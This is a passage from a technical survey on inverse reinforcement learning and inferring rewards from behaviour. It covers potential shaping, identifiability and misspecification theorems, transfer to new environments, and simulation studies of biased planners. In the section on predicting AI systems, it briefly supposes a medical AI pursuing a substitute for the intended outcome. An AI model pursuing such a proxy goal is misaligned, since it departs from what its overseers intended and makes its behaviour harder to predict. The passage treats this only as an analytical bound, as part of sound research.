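Suppose the shopper has \$12 a day for coffee and buns. On Monday coffee costs \$1 and a bun \$2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed. If she buys 2 coffees and 5 buns on Monday, then 5 coffees and 2 buns on Tuesday, she fails the test. Each day she could have bought the other day's bundle for \$9, so she prefers each bundle to the other, and no utility function can fit these purchases.

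But this test is easy to pass. With these prices, a shopper fails only if she buys fewer than 4 coffees on Monday and fewer than 4 buns on Tuesday. A shopper who splits the \$12 at random between coffee and buns, with every split equally likely, has a one-in-three chance of each. She therefore fails one time in nine and passes 89% of the time. If her budget had changed but prices had not, she would have passed every time, because one budget would lie entirely inside the other.

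Economists therefore also calculate how often random choices would pass, a check that Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. The share of random shoppers who fail is the *power* of the test. If an experimenter repeated the two-day test with ten separate pairs of goods, a random shopper would pass all ten only 31% of the time, so passing all ten would be more informative than passing one. Measures of *restrictiveness* apply a similar idea to other kinds of model.

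A test with high power against random choice doesn't necessarily have power against every alternative. A shopper who always spends half her money on coffee and half on buns, without thinking about what she wants, will pass the test at any prices. Her purchases are exactly those of someone who maximises the number of coffees multiplied by the number of buns.

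## Proofs about ambiguous rewards, wrong planners and new environments

Even if the investigator knows exactly how the agent plans and knows its policy in every state, many different rewards would fit that policy. Some of these rewards imply that the agent wants different things, and some predict different behaviour in a new environment.

### Potential shaping

The freedom to choose the value function $V$ when fitting a reward is an example of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The investigator picks a *potential* $\Phi$, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and sets

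$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The reward can now also depend on the next state $s'$. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

To see that a soft-optimal agent behaves the same under both rewards, try $V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s)$ as the new value function. The long-run value of an action becomes

$$Q'(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma V(s')-\gamma\Phi(s')\big]=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

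The value of every action in state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the softened maximum falls by the same amount, which confirms the guess for $V'$. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between action values, so they stay the same.

Suppose an agent spends each day in town A or town B and can stay or move. It gets a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving, the temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. We then assign B a potential of 10 and A a potential of 0.

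| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original long-run value | Shaped long-run value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 73% |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 27% |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 73% |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 27% |

Under the original reward, the agent has no favourite town and mildly dislikes travelling. Under the shaped reward, it seems to love arriving in B and hate leaving. But a round trip from A earns $9-0.9\times10=0$, the same as before, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

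### Which rewards fit each planner

Skalse and Abate worked out every reward that fits a policy under each of the three standard planners. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the investigator knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and what Skalse and Abate call *$S'$-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If a road is blocked on 10% of days, for example, adding 1 to the reward when it is open and subtracting 9 when it is blocked leaves the average unchanged. If an outcome never happens, redistribution can also change its reward by any amount. The same result holds for a maximum causal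 entropy agent, the soft-optimal agent used above.

An optimal agent reveals less, because its policy doesn't show how much worse the other actions are. Formally, the investigator can pick any function $\psi$ as the new value function, and a reward $r'$ fits if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r'(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')\big]\le\psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is one of the agent's optimal actions. This assumes that the agent sometimes takes every action that ties for best. If a driver likes two roads equally but always takes the same one, her behaviour doesn't even reveal that the other is just as good.

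Skalse and Abate also prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, provided the environment and discount factor stay the same. An optimal agent's behaviour doesn't generally determine this ranking. If a driver always takes the best of three roads, for instance, we can't tell which of the other two she prefers.

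### When the assumed planner is wrong

So far the planner has been correct. Let $f$ be the planner the investigator assumes and $g$ the process that really turns the agent's reward $R^*$ into a policy. The investigator sees $g(R^*)$ and returns a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

$$f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$$

The definition of robustness, which first appeared in Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), sets a standard for when two rewards are close enough, such as ranking all policies alike or having the same optimal policies. The planner $f$ is robust to $g$ if four conditions hold:

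1. Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ meet the standard.
2. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can also produce.
3. If $f$ were the true process, any reward that fitted would meet the standard.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

Under the second condition, the wrong planner always fits the policy with zero residual, even when the inferred reward is wrong, so checking the fit can't reveal the error.

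| Assumed planner | Departures that keep the ranking of policies correct | Departures that keep the optimal policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A different temperature | Any process that gives every action some probability and makes the optimal actions the most likely |
| Maximum causal entropy | A different temperature | No simple description |

A wrong temperature is harmless because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same number. The temperature may even depend on the agent's reward.

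An investigator who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about the agent's planner in many ways and still learn which policies are optimal. The agent can choose its inferior actions in any proportions, as long as it takes the optimal ones most often. But a soft-optimal agent can take an inferior action most often. Suppose one fork leads to a single route worth 10 and the other leads to three routes worth 9.5 each. At a temperature of 1, the second fork has a softened value of $9.5+\log 3$, or 10.6, so the agent takes it 65% of the time. The investigator will wrongly conclude that the best route lies that way.

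These theorems assume an investigator with unlimited data and give a yes-or-no answer. To measure the size of an error, Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards that is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. A small distance guarantees that an agent trained on one reward loses little when judged by the other.

### Small errors in the policy, discount factor and transition probabilities

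In practice an investigator estimates the policy from a sample, so the estimate is always slightly off. Skalse and Abate prove that a planner is robust to these small errors if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They also prove that no continuous planner has this property if one measures the difference between policies with Euclidean distance or something similar.

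The reason is clearest when an agent is almost indifferent. At a temperature of 1, an agent that values A over B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and one that values B over A by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time. The two agents have almost identical policies despite their opposite preferences. An observer would need about 160,000 choices from the first agent for its share of A's to be two standard errors above a half. Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero and suggest excluding them. For an agent that picks A 80% of the time, a small error in the policy does little harm.

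A wrong discount factor is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can have a prize worth 10 now or one worth 9 in two steps' time. The later prize counts for $0.81\times9=7.29$, so the agent usually takes the immediate one. The investigator assumes a discount factor of 0.8 and fixes the immediate prize's value at 10. To reproduce the agent's choices exactly, the investigator must value the later prize at $7.29/0.64$, or about 11.4. The model then fits the choices perfectly but gives the later prize the higher value, although the agent values the immediate prize more.

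Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every planner whose behaviour doesn't change under potential shaping, which includes all three standard ones. If the environment has at least one state where the agent's action affects what happens next, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee the right optimal policies. Nor can the investigator guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. Shaping explains why:

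$$r+\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[r+\gamma_2\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\Phi(s')$$

A reward shaped for discount factor $\gamma_1$ contains an extra term when it is used with a different discount factor $\gamma_2$. The potential can be as large as we like, so even a tiny difference between the discount factors can produce a large term. In the two-town example, using the shaped reward with a discount factor of 0.8 is equivalent to adding 1 to the original reward for each day that ends in B. The shaped reward then predicts that the agent will leave A on 62% of days, while the original reward still predicts 27%. A discount factor of 0.899 would also add 1 if the potential of B were 1,000.

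The theorem for transition probabilities is similar. It holds for any planner that ignores $S'$-redistribution, however small the error is and even if it affects only one state. If the road is blocked on 11% of days instead of 10%, a redistribution of +1 and −9 averages −0.1 instead of zero. Multiplying the redistribution by 1,000 makes the average −100. An analyst makes this kind of error by assuming that a driver knows the roads when she doesn't.

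These results all describe the worst case over every possible reward. An investigator who allows only a cost curve with two parameters, as Rust did, excludes most shaped rewards, so the worst cases may lie outside the model. Restricting the reward doesn't remove the problem entirely, though. In the example of the two prizes, only one number was unknown, and the estimate was still wrong.

### A closed road

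Two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can lead to different actions in a new environment. Suppose the road out of town A closes, so an agent that tries to move stays where it is. Under the original reward, moving still gives 0 and staying gives 1, so the agent chooses to stay on 73% of days. The shaped reward gave 9 for moving. If the investigator attaches that 9 to the action of moving, the model predicts that the agent will try to leave on 99.97% of days.

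The old data don't rule this out. While the road was open, trying to leave A always succeeded, so the reward for trying and failing never affected what the agent did.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all three standard planners under any change in the transition probabilities. For every possible observed policy, some two rewards fit it equally well but are at, or arbitrarily close to, the maximum distance of 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never affect the next state. These theorems show that transfer is not guaranteed, but not that it usually fails.

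Cao and colleagues cite a related argument by the economist Robert Lucas, who wrote in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their conditions, including government policy, change. A forecaster who has only fitted the old rules can't rely on them after a reform and needs to know the rewards behind them.

### Watching the agent in several environments

The closed road can also help the investigator, because both actions in A then lead to the same place and the agent's choices depend only on immediate reward. If it stays 73% of the time, staying must be worth 1 more than moving. When the road was open, the same split reflected this difference in reward plus $0.9\,(V(A)-V(B))$. The difference in reward accounts for the whole split, so the two towns must have equal value. This rules out the shaped reward and fixes every reward in the problem up to a constant.

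Cao and colleagues prove the general result for soft-optimal agents whose reward depends only on the state and action. They compare two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. If the two problems differ enough, in a sense the paper defines, then at most one reward, up to a constant, fits both agents.

A good fit is more informative when it is possible that no reward fits. With 10 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted reward has 39 free values, not counting the constant, and can match any 30 free probabilities from one environment. Two environments supply 60 free probabilities, so the model is no longer saturated, and no single reward might fit an agent that acts from habit. But if the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

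Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the investigator choose the environments. They consider an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and separate two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity arises because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive constant never changes an optimal agent's behaviour. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, so no experiment can exclude it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because one environment may not distinguish between two rewards, and experiments in other environments can remove this ambiguity.

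In their maze example, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on square y and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. This shows that the agent values y, and also how the two rewards compare.

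An investigator who could set the transition probabilities freely would need few experiments to find the value of each state. The investigator first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until the best and worst states are known. The agent then chooses between remaining in some other state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The investigator adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the value of that state, and can do this for all the states at once. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1%, about 27 environments are enough.

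Few investigators have that much control. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the investigator could only add or remove walls. The largest reward was 10, and even the best method that used a single maze got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended this work to learners that apply what they have inferred to new tasks.

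Expert demonstrations can be hard to obtain, so the investigator's choice of which environments to try first matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose environments from a fixed list. Their method tries each in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment is expected to give the most new information. They assume a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

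They train a new policy on the inferred reward and measure how far it falls short under the expert's true reward. After the first phase, and with limits on how many demonstrations come from each choice, the worst shortfall across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are listed. An environment outside the list may have a further error that no amount of data removes, because it comes from parts of the reward that no listed environment tests.

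In a simulation with 100 mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The guarantees cover the version with a first phase, which was slower. The program often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it values all the reachable squares equally.

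Villin and colleagues also tested rewards learned from 100 demonstrations in 1,000 new environments. In the more varied of two comparisons, the worst shortfall was 0.126 when the learning environments were chosen actively, 0.196 when they were taken in turn and 0.244 when the reward was learned in a single environment. Behavioural cloning in a single environment, which learns no reward, had a worst shortfall of 0.200. Cloning also beat the single-environment reward in the other comparison, so inferring a reward from one environment was no help in new ones, even though the planner was correct.

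### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Another way to allow for mistakes is to put a limit on their cost without modelling how they arise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the investigator to state how far each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible reward. If $d_k$ is the occupancy measure of demonstrator $k$, scaled to sum to 1, and $\epsilon_k$ is her limit, then the *feasible reward set* contains every reward $r$ that satisfies

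$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every } k$$

The rewards can't be negative and must sum to 1, so that the limits have a fixed scale.

Suppose there are three roads, A, B and C. One driver divides her trips equally between A and B, and the investigator assumes she loses at most 0.1 per trip. B's reward could then be as high as 0.6. A second driver with the same limit divides her trips between A and C. If B's reward were above 0.4, she would lose more than 0.1 per trip by never taking B, so the highest possible reward for B falls to 0.4.

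Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that this set can come close to the set of rewards that would make an ideal demonstrator's policy optimal. This happens if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the ideal one and their limits are small. It can also happen when no demonstrator is close to ideal, provided that their mistakes are varied enough to rule out each wrong reward. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their method's error becomes arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error.

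The guarantees hold only if the stated limits are true. If the investigator assumes a driver loses at most 0.1 when she actually loses 0.3, the set may exclude her actual reward. The investigator could not detect this mistake by checking whether the set is empty, because it always contains a reward that is the same everywhere.

### Predicting choices without knowing beliefs

The theorems of Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh and Kim and colleagues concern the reward. The guarantees of Villin and colleagues concern behaviour, specifically how well a policy trained on the inferred reward performs. A model can be wrong about the reward and still predict behaviour correctly. For example, if the investigator defines the shaped reward by which town the agent leaves and which it enters, the model predicts the agent correctly whichever roads are open, as long as the discount factor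 stays the same, even though it is wrong about the agent's love of arriving in B.

An observer can also know exactly what an agent wants and still be unable to predict its choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that maximises a known quantity using an internal model of the world that the observer can't see. They assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original environment. The observer wants to predict what the system will do in a new environment.

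In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to get a good outcome for as many patients as possible. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is naturally at a certain level in 40% of patients. The problem is to predict which treatment the AI will prefer once its patients take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level.

Under treatment 1, 40% of all patients have that blood pressure and a good outcome, compared with 20% under treatment 0. The observer has never seen what would happen to the other 60% of patients if the drug changed their blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might expect treatment 1 to succeed in 40% to 100% of patients on the drug, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. The believed advantage of treatment 1 therefore lies between $0.4-0.8=-0.4$ and $1-0.2=0.8$, so the AI could prefer either treatment.

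In the simple case where the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z,\text{good})>P_{d^*}(z,\text{good})+1-P_{d^*}(z)$$

where $z$ is the blood pressure that the drug produces. The left side is the lowest success rate the AI could expect from $d$, and the right side is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. If 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, with good outcomes in 80% of all patients under treatment 1 and 50% under treatment 0, the ranges would be 80–90% and 50–60%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1, without knowing the rest of its beliefs.

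These bounds are as tight as the data allow. If they don't exclude a decision, there is a possible internal model that fits all the observed behaviour and makes that decision the best. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the bounds. Weaker assumptions widen them. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment can be off by up to 0.1, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI is pursuing a substitute for the intended outcome that is present in at least 90% of good outcomes, this minimum falls to −0.64.

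The observer also has to know how the environment will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI learns that something about its patients' blood pressure will change, but the change is completely unspecified, the observer can't rule out any decision from the AI's past behaviour.

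## Simulations in which the agent's true parameters are known

To check whether an inferred parameter is right, an investigator needs to know its true value. Nobody knows how many minutes a real driver would give up for a view of the river, but an investigator who simulates a driver chooses that number. Asking people doesn't solve this problem, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*. Researchers who tested a method against people's reports of their rewards would first have to assume how biases affect those reports, and they couldn't tell if the assumption was wrong.

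### Parameter recovery

The standard test is *parameter recovery*, in which researchers simulate an agent with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated behaviour, and compare the fitted parameters with the true ones. Wilson and Collins (2019) describe this procedure in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*.

In Wilson and Collins's example, an agent chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. After each choice, it moves its estimate of that machine's value part of the way towards the result. The *learning rate* is the fraction of the distance it moves. The agent chooses by the exponential formula, with an *inverse temperature* (1 divided by the temperature) that sets how consistently it picks the machine it values more highly. Wilson and Collins simulated the agent 1,000 times with different parameters and fitted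 the model to each set of choices. The fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones, but mainly when the inverse temperature was between 1 and 10.

Recovery fails above that range because the agent rarely picks the worse machine once it has learned both payout rates. The values then differ by 0.6, so the agent picks the worse machine about 2.5 times in 1,000 at an inverse temperature of 10, and about 6 times in a million at 20. As a result, 1,000 choices can't distinguish 20 from 30. Recovery fails below that range because an agent with an inverse temperature near zero chooses almost at random whatever it has learned, so its choices contain almost no information about its learning rate.

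Parameters can also trade off against each other, as the driver's liking for the river and her suspicion of roadworks do. An investigator who simulates a driver who likes the river may recover one who suspects roadworks instead. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other when the true ones were not.

Repeating the test without noise helps to show whether more data would solve the problem. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (2026) reports this check for a task in which people choose between items. Without noise, fitting the model recovered the average values that an agent placed on the items more accurately, but it still recovered the spread of values between items only modestly well. This suggests that the model has too many parameters for the task.

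A different kind of data can improve parameter recovery even when more of the same kind does not. In *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026), slow learning from reward and short-term memory eventually lead to the same choices, so one can be mistaken for the other. A model that used response times as well as choices recovered its parameters better, even though it had more of them.

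### A planner with three mental costs

Jarrett and colleagues built a planner that describes an agent's limits as well as its goals. The agent has a belief $b$ about the current state. It is also unsure how the world works, so it considers several *world models* $m$, each specifying how states change and how reliable observations are. A doctor's world models, for example, might assign different accuracies to the same test.

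The investigator supplies three defaults: a distribution over actions $\pi_0$ (standard guidelines, for instance), a distribution over world models $\sigma_0$ (what an unbiased person would believe from the evidence), and a distribution over beliefs $\varrho_0$. Departing from each default has a cost, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the situations the agent expects to meet:

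- *Decision complexity*, $D(\pi(\cdot\mid b)\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is the effort of choosing differently from the default.
- *Specification complexity*, $D(\sigma(\cdot\mid b,a)\,\|\,\sigma_0)$, measures how far the world models the agent relies on depart from the unbiased ones.
- *Recognition complexity*, $D(\varrho_m(\cdot\mid b,a)\,\|\,\varrho_0)$, measures how surprising the agent's next beliefs are. Here $\varrho_m(b'\mid b,a)$ is the chance, under world model $m$, that its next belief will be $b'$.

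The agent maximises its discounted reward minus $\alpha$ times the first cost, $\beta$ times the second and $\eta$ times the third. Jarrett and colleagues derive these weights as Lagrange multipliers on limits to what the agent can process. They call $1/\alpha$ *flexibility*, $1/\beta$ *optimism* and $1/\eta$ *adaptivity*.

The best plan comes from three nested equations, which make up their Theorem 4:

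$$V(b)=\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\exp\big(Q(b,a)/\alpha\big)$$

$$Q(b,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\sigma_0}\exp\big(K(b,a,m)/\beta\big)$$

$$K(b,a,m)=\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma V(b')-\eta\log\frac{\varrho_m(b'\mid b,a)}{\varrho_0(b')}\Big]$$

$K$ is the value of an action if world model $m$ is true. $Q$ combines these values across world models, and $V$ combines the $Q$ values across actions. As with the soft-optimal equations, a computer starts from any guess for $V$, evaluates the equations from the third to the first, and repeats until the values settle.

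Theorem 5 gives the agent's policy and the weight it puts on each world model:

$$\pi(a\mid b)\propto\pi_0(a)\exp\big(Q(b,a)/\alpha\big),\qquad \sigma(m\mid b,a)\propto\sigma_0(m)\exp\big(K(b,a,m)/\beta\big)$$

When new evidence arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule under each world model and averages the resulting posteriors using the weights $\sigma$. Each update is therefore correct for its world model, and any bias comes from the weights.

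Suppose guidelines lead doctors to retest 80% of the time and treat 20% of the time, and that treating is worth 2 more than retesting. With $\alpha=1$, a doctor treats 65% of the time, which raises her average reward by 0.90 and adds 0.47 to decision complexity. With $\alpha=0.5$ she treats 93% of the time, and with $\alpha=10$ only 23%, close to the guidelines' 20%. If the default gives every action equal probability, the world model is certain and $\eta$ is zero, the formula again gives the soft-optimal policy.

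Suppose an optimistic agent initially thinks a test is equally likely to be 60% or 80% accurate, and that testing is worth 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. With $\beta=1.25$, its optimism raises the weight on 80% accuracy from 50% to 83%, because testing is worth more in that case. If the agent starts with a 50% belief in disease, one positive test raises that belief to 77%, and a second raises it to 91% with the same weights. An unbiased agent would reach 70% and then 84%. The bias disappears as $\beta$ grows, and a negative $\beta$ makes the agent pessimistic.

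An agent with a large positive value of the third parameter, $\eta$, is averse to surprising changes in its beliefs, so it is more willing to decide on the evidence it already has. The parameter does not affect how the agent interprets each result.

### From planner to likelihood

To fit the planner, the investigator picks trial values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$, solves the equations, and runs the agent's belief forward through the recorded observations. The policy then gives the probability of each recorded action at the belief $b_t$ that the agent would have held, and the log-likelihood is

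$$\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid b_t)$$

up to terms that don't depend on the parameters. The best-fitting parameters maximise this sum. The published definition of the inverse planner (Equation 24) has "argmin" where it needs "argmax", and followed literally it would return the worst fit. The slip doesn't affect the experiments, in which Jarrett and colleagues sampled from a posterior distribution.

The fit samples the logarithms of the three parameters, which keeps all three positive. It can therefore describe one agent as less optimistic than another but can't describe any agent as pessimistic.

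### A simulated diagnosis

Jarrett and colleagues tested the method on a simulated doctor. Half of the patients have a disease. At each step the doctor either orders a test or stops and declares the patient diseased or healthy. The reward is −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one. Tests are right 70% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.95.

After $n$ positive tests in a row, the correct belief in disease is $0.7^n/(0.7^n+0.3^n)$. At a belief $p$, declaring disease is worth $10p-36(1-p)$, or $46p-36$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 78%. Working backwards through the possible results gives the value of testing again for a perfectly rational doctor who knows how accurate the tests are.

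| Positive tests in a row | Belief in disease | Value of declaring disease | Value of testing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −13.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 70% | −3.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The rational doctor stops after three tests. After two, declaring disease already has a positive value, but another test is worth 0.4 more. A bias small enough to shift the values by only that much can therefore make a doctor stop early.

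The simulated doctors were uncertain of the tests' accuracy, and their world models varied around the true accuracy in steps of ten percentage points. Jarrett and colleagues generated 1,000 trajectories for fitting and first checked flexibility alone, setting the true $\alpha$ to 0.00001, 0.5 and 10. The posteriors distinguished the three values. At the lowest value, the data can show only that $\alpha$ is small, because a doctor with $\alpha=0.001$ would also take the best action almost every time.

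The main test compared two simulated doctors who both tend to stop testing after two positive results. The over-optimistic doctor ($\beta=1.25$, $\eta=0.001$) overreacts to each result and thinks she has more evidence than she does. The non-adaptive doctor ($\beta=1{,}000$, $\eta=75$) reads the evidence correctly but needs less of it before committing.

Jarrett and colleagues then fitted both doctors' behaviour in the usual way, by assuming perfect rationality and inferring the reward. The inferred ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a correct one was −2.70 ± 0.31 for the over-optimistic doctor and −2.60 ± 0.29 for the non-adaptive one. The true ratio was −3.60 for both. Reward inference therefore underestimated how much both doctors cared about mistakes, and its estimates were too similar to distinguish them.

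This happens because any penalty between about 11 and 32 for a wrong diagnosis makes a rational doctor stop testing and declare disease after two positive tests, and both estimates, equivalent to penalties of 27 and 26, lie in that range. For a penalty of 27, direct calculation gives a value of 4.3 for declaring disease at that point and 3.9 for testing again.

When Jarrett and colleagues instead fixed the reward at its true value and inferred $\beta$ and $\eta$, the posteriors for the two doctors lay in different places, each consistent with that doctor's real bias. The two doctors must therefore behave somewhat differently.

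The richer model succeeded here, but the comparison favoured it. It was given the true reward and the planner that had generated the data, while reward inference could account for the bias only by altering the reward, which hadn't changed. If a doctor's own penalty for a mistake is 30, it is rational for her to stop after two tests, and an investigator who fixes the penalty at 36 will wrongly infer that she is biased. The study doesn't show whether the data could separate bias from reward if both were unknown. Hüyük has published the simulation code, so this could be tested.

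### Drivers who ignore the ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a different limit. Their simulated driver can't attend to everything on the road, so she picks a set of objects $C$, plans as if nothing else existed, and drives on that plan. She chooses the set with probability

$$P(C\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(V(s,\pi_C)-|C|+\sum_i\lambda_i\,n_i(C)\Big)$$

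Here $V(s,\pi_C)$ is the reward she would really get from the simplified plan, $|C|$ is the number of objects she has to keep in mind, and $n_i(C)$ is the number of visible objects of type $i$ in $C$. The weight $\lambda_i$ is her bias towards noticing objects of that type. Suppose that allowing for a patch of ice would raise her expected reward by 10. Attending to the ice carries a penalty of 1, so without a bias she nearly always attends to it. With a weight of −10 for ice, she attends to it 27% of the time.

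The investigator infers the weights by maximum likelihood, summing the probability of the trajectory over every set the agent might have attended to. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, using 125 trips from each driver. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the one for parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, so the driver also forfeits the reward of 100 for reaching the goal. Almost any driver therefore attends to a car in her way, whatever her bias, and ignoring a car that isn't in her way doesn't change how she drives.

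The researchers also looked for a case in which reward inference would fail. In one scenario, a driver with a bias against noticing ice drove over two icy patches between cones about equally often. They modelled 100 of her trips as if she saw everything. They kept the true rewards, added an unknown bonus for driving on ice, and fitted the bonus together with the discount factor and two kinds of random error. The fitted driver was much more erratic than the original, sometimes missed the goal, and visited the first patch but largely avoided the second.

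This failure shows that a short, readable list of rewards can be the wrong way to describe a limit on attention. Banerjee and colleagues present it as evidence that a suitable reward doesn't always exist, but they tried only a very small family of rewards, in one scenario that they had picked for the purpose. If the reward could depend on the action and the driver's whole history, a soft-optimal planner could match her behaviour as closely as anyone liked, as it can for any agent.

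To test the method in realistic traffic, Banerjee and colleagues used ten scenes from recordings of real driving published by the driverless-car company Waymo. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a program trained by reinforcement learning drove the car under study, attending to only one other vehicle at a time. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different biases about the relative motion of other cars, and reliably recovered the biases from 80 short trips per driver, about 12 minutes of driving. They name a test on human behaviour as an important next step.

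### Assuming the wrong planner

In all of these tests, the investigator who succeeded had the right planner. Chan and colleagues had earlier simulated what happens without it. They built agents with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and placed them in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. They scored each inference by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. An observer who ignored the data and treated all 64 rewards as equally likely would score 4.16.

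Treating a biased agent as merely noisy could do worse than ignoring the data, because the observer became confident of the wrong reward. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than assuming noise.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help an observer who models it correctly. In one traffic example, a rational driver merges the same way whether she likes high speed or low speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if she likes high speed and stays in lane if she likes low speed, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour shows what she likes. In the random environments, every bias tested made the reward easier to infer at some strength, except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

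Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. They first considered continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They proved that, for any assumed planner and any data, the true policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state and still make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of the largest possible. But the proof relies on a contrived case, in which a person has a special liking for the exact steering angles in the data, and only under certain rewards.

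Their second theorem excludes such cases. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least some amount $c$, as the reward parameters $\theta$ vary. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi_{\text{true}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{assumed}})\big]$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter and $\hat\theta$ the inferred one. For an agent choosing between options A and B, with a ratio of value gap to temperature between −1.39 and 1.39, $c$ is 0.16. A divergence of 0.01 from the assumed planner then limits the typical error in that ratio to about 0.35.

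The theorem assumes that the data determine a unique reward, which excludes the ambiguity that causes Skalse and Abate's worst cases. The curvature condition can also fail. It roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this is false.

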